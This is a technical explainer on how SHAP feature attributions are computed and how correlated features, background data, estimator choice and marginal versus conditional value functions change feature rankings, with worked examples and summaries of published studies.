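# How correlated features and data encoding change SHAP attributions

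## What SHAP computes and how it ranks features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It divides the difference between a prediction and a reference average among the model's inputs, giving each input a positive or negative number. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They took the division rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley had derived it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) as a way to value each player's part in a joint game.

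Lenders, hospitals and public services use SHAP to justify decisions, and people usually read its output as a ranked list of the features that mattered most (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). That ranking can change when features are correlated, when someone retrains the model, or when the same information is encoded in different columns. Finding the cause of such a change requires knowing what SHAP computes.

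SHAP is usually applied to a table in which each row describes one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column holds one feature, such as age or income. A trained model is a function $f$ that takes a row $x$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$, such as a cost or a probability. A feature's SHAP value, also called its attribution, is its share of the difference between one prediction and the reference average.

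### The Shapley formula

Suppose a model predicts yearly medical costs from two columns: whether a person is over 60, and whether the person smokes. It predicts €1,000 for a younger non-smoker, €1,400 for a non-smoker over 60, €1,800 for a younger smoker and €3,000 for a smoker over 60. To explain the €3,000 prediction with the younger non-smoker as the reference, we need to divide the €2,000 difference between age and smoking. Changing age first adds €400, and then changing smoking adds €1,600. In the opposite order, smoking adds €800 and age adds €1,200. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders.

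| Order | Age adds | Smoking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | €400 | €1,600 |
| Smoking first | €1,200 | €800 |
| Average (SHAP value) | €800 | €1,200 |

For the general case, let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features and $S$ a subset of them, called a coalition. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

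The bracket is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. There are $M!$ orders; the features in $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the features after $i$ in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three features, the cases where $i$ comes first or last each have weight 1/3, and the two cases where one other feature precedes it each have weight 1/6. The sum is therefore the average of what $i$ adds over all orders, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) also give it in that form in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

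The averaging matters only when features interact, as age and smoking do here, or when knowing one feature changes what to expect of another. In a linear model with independent features, each feature adds the same amount in every order. Lundberg and Lee show that this amount is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

Several properties of the formula come up again and again in arguments about SHAP:

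- **Efficiency.** The shares sum to the prediction minus the reference average, $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$. In the example, €800 and €1,200 make up the €2,000.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
- **Null player.** A feature that never changes the value function gets zero.
- **Linearity.** The shares for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the shares for each.

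Shapley's original list had three axioms because one of them, efficiency, requires both that the shares add up to the total and that players who add nothing get zero. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, this axiom applies to any coalition that by itself determines the value of every other coalition, and it requires the members' shares to add up to that coalition's whole value. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set, which includes a property they call consistency. It requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before.

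Either set of axioms gives a unique division, but only after someone has chosen the value function $v$, and the axioms don't specify how to choose it. This choice affects how to interpret the null-player property, for example. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this property as a statement about the model. A column that the model does not use can still change the expected output if it carries information about columns that the model does use. If $v$ accounts for this information, the unused column gets a share.

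### Missing features and background data

The value function $v(S)$ was easy to find with a single reference person, but it is harder in general because most trained models need a value in every column. If income is left blank, the model either fails or handles the blank in its own way, and neither gives the prediction without income. One remedy is to train a separate model on every subset of columns, as in Shapley regression values, an older method that Lundberg and Lee describe. This takes a lot of computation, since ten columns have 1,024 subsets. Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to call the result an explanation of the original model, because most of the models involved are different ones.

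SHAP keeps the one trained model and fills the gaps. For each coalition the explainer takes the known values from the row under explanation, copies the rest from another row, and runs the model on the hybrid. It repeats this for $K$ such rows $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$, the background data, and averages:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. With $S$ empty, this is the average prediction over the background, which serves as the reference average. Filling in missing features independently of the known ones, as here, gives marginal SHAP; drawing them from their distribution given the known ones gives conditional SHAP.

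The choice of background can reverse a ranking. Adding a younger smoker to the background of the medical-cost example, so that it holds two people, raises the reference average from €1,000 to €1,400. With only age known, the average output is €2,200 (the mean of €1,400 and €3,000), and with only smoking known it is €1,800. SHAP now attributes €1,000 to age and €600 to smoking. Age ranks above smoking, even though the model and the person are the same, because half of the comparison group smokes and smoking therefore explains less of the difference. Both rankings are correct for their own reference group.

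Using a single row of zeros as the reference is riskier, because what zero means often depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that makes the same predictions whether its gender column codes men as 0 or as 1. With zero as the reference, gender's attribution for a man's prediction is 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second. Using the column's mean instead makes the two attributions agree.

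In practice, computing time limits the size of the background. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a clustered summary of the data for larger ones. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 rows of a credit dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. They used 100 background rows and all 1,024 possible coalitions of the dataset's ten features.

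### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Each added column doubles the number of coalitions. One medical dataset in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) has 79 features and so about $6 \times 10^{23}$ coalitions, too many to enumerate. An estimator is an algorithm that computes or approximates the shares without enumerating every coalition. Two estimators appear in most of the experiments on SHAP's stability.

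KernelSHAP works with any model. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are in $S$. The fitted coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values if each coalition has the weight $(M-1)\,/\,\bigl[\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)\bigr]$. These weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. By default the software evaluates $2M + 2048$ coalitions, or 2,088 out of roughly a million for 20 features, so a second run with a different sample can return somewhat different SHAP values. Since version 0.47.0, the default settings also select only the top ten features for the regression, so a user who wants a full ranking of a wide table has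 to change the feature selection setting.

TreeSHAP works only with decision trees and sums of trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted models. A tree sends each row through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds a number. The algorithm passes down the tree once, tracking what proportion of the coalitions of each size would reach each leaf, which is enough to recover the Shapley weights. Its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth, whereas enumerating every coalition takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can add up the results from each tree. It samples no coalitions, so repeated runs on the same model and background agree. It computes exact Shapley values for either of two value functions, which differ in how they handle missing features. According to the SHAP documentation, the algorithm fills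 them in from background rows if the user supplies any (100 to 1,000 random rows is a good size), and otherwise uses counts of the training rows that went down each branch. For a classifier built with the XGBoost library, the SHAP values by default add up to the log-odds rather than the probability, and a comparison of two rankings should use the same scale for both.

### From shares to rankings

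For a single row, SHAP ranks features by absolute SHAP value, so a feature that lowers a prediction by 5 ranks above one that raises it by 4. For a dataset, it ranks them by global importance, which SHAP's *bar plot* documentation defines as a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over all the given rows.

A feature's global rank can differ from its rank for an individual row. For example, if age has SHAP values of +3, −3, +3 and −3 for four patients, and a rare illness has values of 0, 0, 0 and +8, then the global importance of age is 3 and that of the illness is 2. Age ranks first overall, although the illness matters far more for the fourth patient. (Without the absolute values, age would average zero and rank last.) In their mortality data, Lundberg and colleagues found that many medical measurements had low global importance but very large effects for a few people. An experiment that finds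 a stable global ranking may therefore miss considerable changes in the SHAP values of individual rows.

Ranking stability is the agreement between rankings from repeated runs, and researchers mostly measure it in two ways. One is the Spearman rank correlation, which *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applies to a set of features that the user cares about. For $n$ features without ties it equals

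$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The other measure is top-$k$ overlap, the number of features that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings, divided by $k$; *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses it under the name feature agreement. Hwang and colleagues prefer the Jaccard version, which divides by the number of different features in the two lists together. Two top-three lists with two features in common have an overlap of 2/3 but a Jaccard similarity of 1/2, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

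Near-ties make all of these measures jumpy. Here are two runs on the same loan applicant:

| Feature | Run 1 | Rank | Run 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.301 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| Debt | 0.300 | 2 | 0.302 | 1 |
| Age | 0.120 | 3 | 0.120 | 3 |
| Years in job | 0.050 | 4 | 0.050 | 4 |
| Region | 0.010 | 5 | 0.010 | 5 |

Debt has replaced income as the most important feature, although no share has moved by more than 0.002, which is less than one per cent of its size. The Spearman correlation is 0.9. Top-1 overlap has fallen from 1 to 0, while top-2 overlap is still 1. With 20 features, the same swap would leave the Spearman correlation above 0.998, so a high correlation across many features can mislead readers who look only at the top few. Ranks can also miss large changes. If every share halves, or if income goes from +0.301 to −0.301, the ranking stays the same. Reports of stability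 or instability therefore mean little without the sizes of the shares behind the ranks.

Four things determine the SHAP value a user sees for a given row. The first is the trained model. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of classifier on ten features of 1,500 people from the UK Biobank health database, to distinguish those who had had a heart attack from those who had not. The four had comparable accuracy, but SHAP ranked body mass index last for the decision tree and logistic regression, seventh for the support vector machine and third for gradient-boosted trees. The second is how missing features are filled in, including the choice of background data. Hwang and colleagues treat the background as part of what SHAP estimates, because a different background defines a different value function and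 therefore a different correct answer. The third is the set of columns treated as players. Replacing one age column with four age bands changes both the number of players and the coalitions over which the formula averages. The fourth is the estimator, which may compute the value exactly, as TreeSHAP does for its own value function, or approximate it from a sample of coalitions.

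## Correlated inputs and the treatment of missing features

Correlation between features can change SHAP values even when the trained model stays the same. If height and weight are correlated, a person's height gives information about their weight, which an explainer can use or ignore when it treats weight as missing. For a fixed model, any difference between two sets of SHAP values comes from the data or from the rule for filling in missing features.

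### Two value functions

Let $x$ be the row under explanation and $X$ a random row from the data. Marginal and conditional SHAP put different value functions into the same Shapley formula:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a man is 195 cm tall. Marginal SHAP averages the model's output over the weights of everybody in the background data, while conditional SHAP averages over the weights of people who are about 195 cm tall. If height and weight were independent, the two averages would be equal. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call marginal SHAP "off-manifold" and conditional SHAP "on-manifold". The data manifold is the region that real rows occupy.

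The split goes back to Lundberg and Lee, who defined $v(S)$ as the conditional expectation but computed the marginal one, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Both versions are now in common use. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), the shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the R package shapr estimates conditional ones. Two analysts can therefore get different feature rankings for the same prediction if one uses shap and the other uses shapr.

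### How correlation moves shares in a linear model

Suppose $f(x) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where both features are Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$. When only $x_1$ is known, marginal SHAP in effect replaces $x_2$ with its overall mean, which is 0. Conditional SHAP replaces it with the mean of $x_2$ among rows that share this value of $x_1$, which for Gaussian features is $r x_1$. This gives the following values for the four coalitions:

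| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1 + r b_2 x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2 + r b_1 x_2$ |
| Both | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ |

The marginal shares are simply $b_1x_1$ and $b_2x_2$. For conditional SHAP, averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 + r b_2)x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1x_1 - r b_1x_2) = b_1x_1 + \tfrac{r}{2}(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2),$$

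and $\phi_2$ is $b_2x_2$ minus the same correction. Correlation moves an amount from one feature to the other and leaves the total alone.

The correction can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Let $b = (1, 0)$, so that the model returns $x_1$ regardless of $x_2$, and let $x = (1, 1)$ and $r = 0.9$. The marginal shares are 1 and 0, and the conditional shares are 0.55 and 0.45. Knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.9, and the Shapley formula credits $x_2$ with half of that increase. If $x_2$ is −1 instead, the prediction is still 1, but the conditional shares become 1.45 and −0.45, because knowing $x_2$ now lowers the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to −0.9.

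A modest correlation can reverse a ranking. With $b = (2, 1)$ and $x = (1, 1.5)$, the marginal shares are 2 and 1.5 for any correlation $r$. The conditional shares are $2 - r$ and $1.5 + r$, so $x_2$ ranks first when $r$ exceeds 0.25. At $r = 0.9$, the conditional shares are 1.1 and 2.4.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, compared marginal and conditional SHAP attributions for a mortgage-default model. The model used boosted trees and 28 features summarising a year of each customer's bank balances and transactions. The two methods gave similar attributions to features that were almost independent of the rest, such as the variability of transfers into the checking account, but very different ones to the highest checking-account balance, which was strongly related to many other features. The disagreement remained when Aas and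 colleagues sorted the features into 12 groups of related ones and added up the attributions within each group. For one customer, the group that raised the default probability most under conditional SHAP lowered it most under marginal SHAP.

Marginal shares don't depend on $r$ in models without interactions, such as linear models, but they can when features interact. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with the same two Gaussian features, the average prediction over real rows equals $r$, and each marginal share at $x = (1, 1)$ is $(1 - r)/2$. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, both shares shrink from 0.5 to 0.05, because the average prediction moves closer to this row's prediction of 1. A fixed model's marginal SHAP values can therefore change when it is applied to a population where the same features are more strongly correlated.

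### Models that agree on every real row

Credit for an unused feature looks like a plain mistake, but marginal SHAP has a weakness of its own. Suppose a table stores the same measurement twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every row. For any number $c$, the model

$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

returns the same prediction on every real row, since the bracket is always zero. At $x = (1, 1)$, with both means at 0, the shares are:

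| $c$ | Model | Marginal shares | Conditional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −0.5 | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −1 | $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 9 | $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 10 and −9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

No test on real data could distinguish these models, yet marginal SHAP can rank either column first and give it any share of the credit. Conditional SHAP always splits the credit equally between the two columns, because knowing either one determines the prediction.

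Near-equivalent models can give very different attributions even when the features are not exact copies. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the predictions of $f_0$ and $f_1$ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, while the predictions of $f_0$ have a standard deviation of 1. The marginal shares at $(1, 1)$ still change from 1 and 0 for $f_0$ to 2 and −1 for $f_1$. Which of these models a user gets depends on training.

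Frye and colleagues show how large such families can be. If $n$ features vary in only $d$ independent directions, real rows satisfy $n - d$ constraints like $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Adding the left side of any constraint to any of the $n$ inputs leaves predictions on real data unchanged, so the family has $n(n-d)$ dimensions. Eight features that vary in two directions would give 48. Frye and colleagues also trained two neural networks that agreed on 98.5% of the rows in a census dataset. Conditional SHAP explained both similarly, but the marginal importance of sex was zero for the second network, so marginal SHAP can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

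### Impossible rows

The marginal shares in the table differ because marginal SHAP evaluates the models on rows that never occur. To explain $(1, 1)$ with a background row $(-1, -1)$, it builds the hybrid row $(1, -1)$, which breaks the rule that the columns are equal. On this row, the model with $c = 0$ returns 1 and the model with $c = 9$ returns 19.

When the correlation is imperfect, many hybrids are possible but unlikely to occur in real data. If two standardized Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.9, their values lie more than one standard deviation apart in about 2.5% of real rows. In hybrids that take each value from a different random row, the figure is 48%. The model has to extrapolate on such hybrids because few or no training rows resemble them. Hooker and Mentch documented this problem in *Please Stop Permuting Features* in 2019.

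Frye and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial data with a known explanation. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In a normal row, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five are noisy readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, separated the two kinds of row perfectly. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest shares to the first five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often at every noise level.

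Suppose an outlier's first five features are 0 and its last 15 are 1, and only the last 15 are in the coalition. The explainer fills in the first five from random rows, about half of which have 0s there. About half of the resulting hybrids therefore match the outlier's pattern, and the forest flags them, which makes the first five features seem to contribute less than they do. Flagging these hybrids is reasonable because they do look like outliers. Marginal SHAP can therefore fail even when the model extrapolates sensibly, because splicing rows together produces a misleading comparison group.

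Strong correlations also distorted a global measure. Frye and colleagues average each feature's attribution for the predicted probability of the correct class, without taking absolute values as global importance does. This divides the model's accuracy above a baseline among the features. They trained a neural network to use eight physical characteristics, including four weights and three lengths, to classify abalone, a kind of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. Marginal SHAP gave one feature a large negative value, as if the network would have done better without it. Conditional SHAP gave every feature a positive value.

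### The dispute over the value function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal filling on causal grounds. They separate a feature in the world, such as a person's weight, from the number that someone enters in the model's weight field. Only the entered numbers cause the output. To find out what an input contributes, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the remaining inputs with their usual joint distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, this is

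$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. The argument needs no theory of how height affects weight in people, since editing a form changes nobody's body. On this view Lundberg and Lee had the right software and the wrong theory, and better estimates of the conditional expectation only make SHAP worse.

Another objection to conditional SHAP concerns the axioms. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that researchers apply the Shapley value to models in many ways, with very different results, so the theorem that only one division satisfies the axioms doesn't single out a method. They also object that some versions give credit to features the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with the model $f(x) = x_1$ and two yes/no features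 that are always equal and are "yes" half the time. When both are "yes", the prediction is 1/2 above average, and conditional SHAP attributes 1/4 to each feature, including $x_2$, which the model doesn't use.

A feature the model ignores can get a nonzero share without violating the null-player property, which applies to the value function and not the model. But a user who has read that "irrelevant features get zero" will wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature.

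Sundararajan and Najmi raise a similar problem about symmetry, which also affects marginal SHAP. Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. At the row $(2, 2)$ the two inputs have the same value and play the same part in the model, but their attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because 2 is a common value for $x_1$ and a rare one for $x_2$, so $x_2$ accounts for more of the difference between the prediction and the average. Their reply is convincing if the question is about departure from an average. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a version they call Baseline Shapley, which has its own uniqueness theorem.

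Aas and colleagues favor conditional SHAP because they want $v(S)$ to resemble the prediction for the row being explained when only the features in $S$ are known. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. For example, someone who knows that a man is 195 cm tall would not guess his medical costs by averaging over people who weigh 50 kg.

Frye and colleagues add that conditional SHAP reflects the information in each feature rather than how one particular model computes its output. If a classifier's predicted probabilities are exactly right, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ equals the true probability of the outcome given the features in $S$. They checked this on drug-use survey data by training a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the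 ten answers and used the accuracy of each forest as the value function. The resulting attributions matched the original forest's conditional SHAP values but not its marginal ones.

Experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because each side measures error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues took linear models with random coefficients, some of them set to zero, and treated $b_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true contribution. Marginal SHAP came much closer to it than conditional SHAP did. But that formula is the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, so the result shows only how far conditional SHAP lies from marginal SHAP. Aas and colleagues treat exact conditional SHAP values as the truth, so the error they find for marginal SHAP is likewise its distance from conditional SHAP.

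*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, describes marginal SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. The purpose of the explanation is a better guide to choosing between them than the axioms. An engineer who suspects that a model reads a corrupted column needs marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP could attribute part of the prediction to that column even if the model ignored it. Conditional SHAP is more useful to a medical researcher looking for risk markers, because marginal SHAP may give all the credit to one of two equally informative blood tests. Neither method is quite right for a loan applicant who asks what to change, because marginal SHAP treats income as if it could change while savings stayed the same, and conditional SHAP credits income with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it.

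### Estimating conditional SHAP

A practical disadvantage of conditional SHAP is that the conditional distributions are unknown and have to be estimated. A dataset rarely contains several rows with exactly the same height, blood pressure and age, and a model with ten features has 1,022 coalitions to condition on, excluding the empty and full ones. Marginal SHAP only has to fill in the missing features with values copied from the background data.

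Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, divide the available estimators into methods that sample the missing features and methods that skip the sampling and predict $v(S)$ directly. The sampling methods differ in how they model the data:

- **Gaussian.** This method assumes that all features are jointly Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The missing features then have conditional mean $\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$, which for two standardized features is the $r x_1$ of the linear example.
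- **Gaussian copula.** Each feature keeps its observed distribution, and only the dependence between features follows the Gaussian pattern.
- **Empirical.** Missing values come from training rows that resemble the explained row in its known features. A row at distance $D$ gets weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. A small $\sigma$ uses only very similar rows, and a very large one gives all rows equal weight, which is marginal SHAP again.
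- **Generative.** A flexible model learns the conditional distributions. It can be a set of decision trees, one for each coalition, or a single neural network that learns to fill in masked values.

The direct methods work because the conditional expectation minimises squared error, so a regression trained to predict the model's output $f(x)$ from only the columns in $S$ estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. *Separate* regression trains a new model for each coalition, while *surrogate* regression trains one model for all coalitions on rows with some values masked.

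How much correlation does it take before the choice matters? Very little, according to Aas and colleagues. In a simulation with three Gaussian features and a linear model, they raised the pairwise correlation from 0 to 0.98. Marginal filling estimated conditional SHAP well at zero correlation, but every conditional estimator beat it once the correlation passed 0.05. They also tried a harder case, with ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model of a step-shaped function. The mean absolute errors, measured against exact conditional SHAP values, were:

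| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (marginal filling) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

The combined method did best because similar rows are easy to find when they must match on two or three features but hard to find when they must match on eight.

Olsen and colleagues ran a broader comparison with eight Gaussian features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and features further apart had weaker correlations. At zero correlation, marginal filling was among the more accurate methods. At 0.3 and 0.5, methods that assume the right distribution generally had the smallest errors, followed by the generative methods in most settings. At 0.9, separate regressions became more accurate than the generative methods, and marginal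 filling was often the worst method. The Gaussian method had an unfair advantage because the data were Gaussian. When they repeated the simulations with skewed, heavy-tailed features, this method became less accurate, and the masked-value network was generally second only to the method that assumed the correct distribution.

Training set size also matters. Marginal filling did relatively better with 100 rows than with 1,000, and relatively worse with 5,000 or more. Learning a conditional distribution takes data, and on a small sample the extra noise in the estimate may outweigh the benefit of conditioning.

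The exact SHAP values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues scored estimators indirectly, using the squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated $v(S)$, averaged over rows and coalitions. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect estimator scores above zero because a subset of the features can't fully determine the prediction. Scores can be compared only within a dataset.

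| Dataset | Mean absolute correlation | Marginal filling | Best conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.169 |
| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 |
| Red wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

The gap is by far the largest for abalone, where all the features measure size in some way. A gap remains for the census data, but the correlation of 0.06 covers only the continuous columns and leaves out categorical columns such as marital status and relationship, which are clearly related.

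A poor conditional estimator can perform worse than marginal filling. On the census data, a surrogate neural network modelled on the one by Frye and colleagues scored 0.085, about twice as bad as marginal filling. Frye and colleagues had reported the opposite on census data, with 0.025 for their own network and 0.034 for marginal filling. They were explaining a different model, but the contrast still suggests that the estimator's performance depends heavily on tuning and implementation. Switching to conditional SHAP for more trustworthy rankings therefore introduces a new source of error, and an analyst who does so should at least check that the estimator beats marginal filling on this score.

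Greater accuracy can also require much more computation. On the census data, marginal filling took 70 minutes of processor time, while the best conditional method, which fits a separate boosted-tree model for each of 16,382 coalitions, took 35 days.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) try to reduce this computation with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a set of new rows, and predicts the new rows' outcomes in one pass with no further training. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen give it only the columns in $S$, with the explained model's predictions as the outcome. When they repeated one of the hardest simulations from the 2023 comparison, TabPFN came close to the generative methods at a correlation of 0.3 and beat them at 0.5 and 0.9,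 though methods that assumed Gaussian data remained the most accurate on Gaussian data. Across simulated and real datasets, TabPFN was the best method in most cases. In the others, it was only slightly behind the best method and ran in a fraction of the time. It did especially well when the explained model was smooth.

None of these methods by itself measures how uncertain a conditional share is. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) addresses this with copulas and influence functions. Influence functions are used to work out how an estimate varies from sample to sample.

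### TreeSHAP's path-dependent option

In the experiment by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP's values were nearly as far from conditional SHAP values as KernelSHAP's were, although TreeSHAP's designers meant it to account for some of the dependence between features. This is because its path-dependent option doesn't use background rows. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that reached it.

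A small tree shows what goes wrong. Two yes/no features are each "yes" in half of the rows, and they agree in 90% of rows. The tree returns 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so its average prediction is 0.45. It splits on $x_1$ first and then on $x_2$. For a row with two yeses:

| Value function | $v$ with only $x_1$ known | $v$ with only $x_2$ known | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
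| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.075 |

When only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm returns the conditional answer, because it follows the "yes" branch, where 90% of the training rows also have a "yes" for $x_2$. When only $x_2$ is known, it returns the marginal answer, because it assigns half the weight to each branch of the split on $x_1$ without using the fact that $x_2$ is "yes". This mixture gives $x_1$ more than six times the share of $x_2$, although the two features play the same role in the data and the function. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first would return the same output for every row, even impossible ones, but would swap the shares.

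Trees tend to split first on the features that predict best, so the path-dependent option favours features that are already strong. In the drug-use forest studied by Frye and colleagues, the path-dependent values roughly followed the marginal ones, but the most predictive drug got a larger value and the others got somewhat smaller ones. In the ten-feature Gaussian simulation by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP was slightly closer to conditional SHAP than KernelSHAP was at low and medium correlation, but further from it at high correlation. A user who wants marginal SHAP from a tree model should therefore pass background rows explicitly, while one who wants conditional SHAP needs a different tool.

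### Causal Shapley values

In marginal SHAP, a known feature never changes the expected value of a missing one, while in conditional SHAP it always does if the two are correlated. In causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, it does so only if the known feature is a cause of the missing one. Heskes and colleagues use the same "do" notation as Janzing and colleagues but apply it to the features in the world rather than to the model's input fields. For example, setting a person's smoking status changes their expected lung capacity, but setting their lung capacity doesn't change whether they smoke.

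A related approach restricts the orders instead. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over coalitions that fit the causal structure, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains, so that a cause always comes before its effect. For a linear model with marginal filling this changes nothing, because each feature adds the same amount in every order. With conditional filling it can change a great deal. The two-feature Gaussian example shows the range. Let the model be $f(x) = x_2$, with $x = (1, 1)$ and $r = 0.9$:

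| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Causal, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, with $x_1$ before $x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Similar reasoning applies when one column determines another by definition, as a postcode determines a region. *RelShap* (2026) analyses a linear model $\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2$ in which $x_2$ is a function of $x_1$. If $x_1$ is known, the explainer fills in the matching $x_2$. If only $x_2$ is known, it uses the overall average of $x_1$, since many postcodes share a region. Half of the derived column's marginal attribution, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_2 - \mathbb{E}[X_2])$, then moves to the column that determines it. The rule avoids impossible pairs of postcode and region whenever the postcode is known.

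When one column is derived from another, the causal direction is known. For other correlated features, it has to be assumed or inferred. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to infer it from the data, using one algorithm to search for a causal graph and another to estimate the strength of the effects. The data cannot always determine the direction, because two correlated Gaussian features can have the same joint distribution whether $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or a hidden variable causes both. In that case, choosing between an attribution of 0.45 and zero for $x_1$ in the table requires knowledge from outside the model and the dataset.

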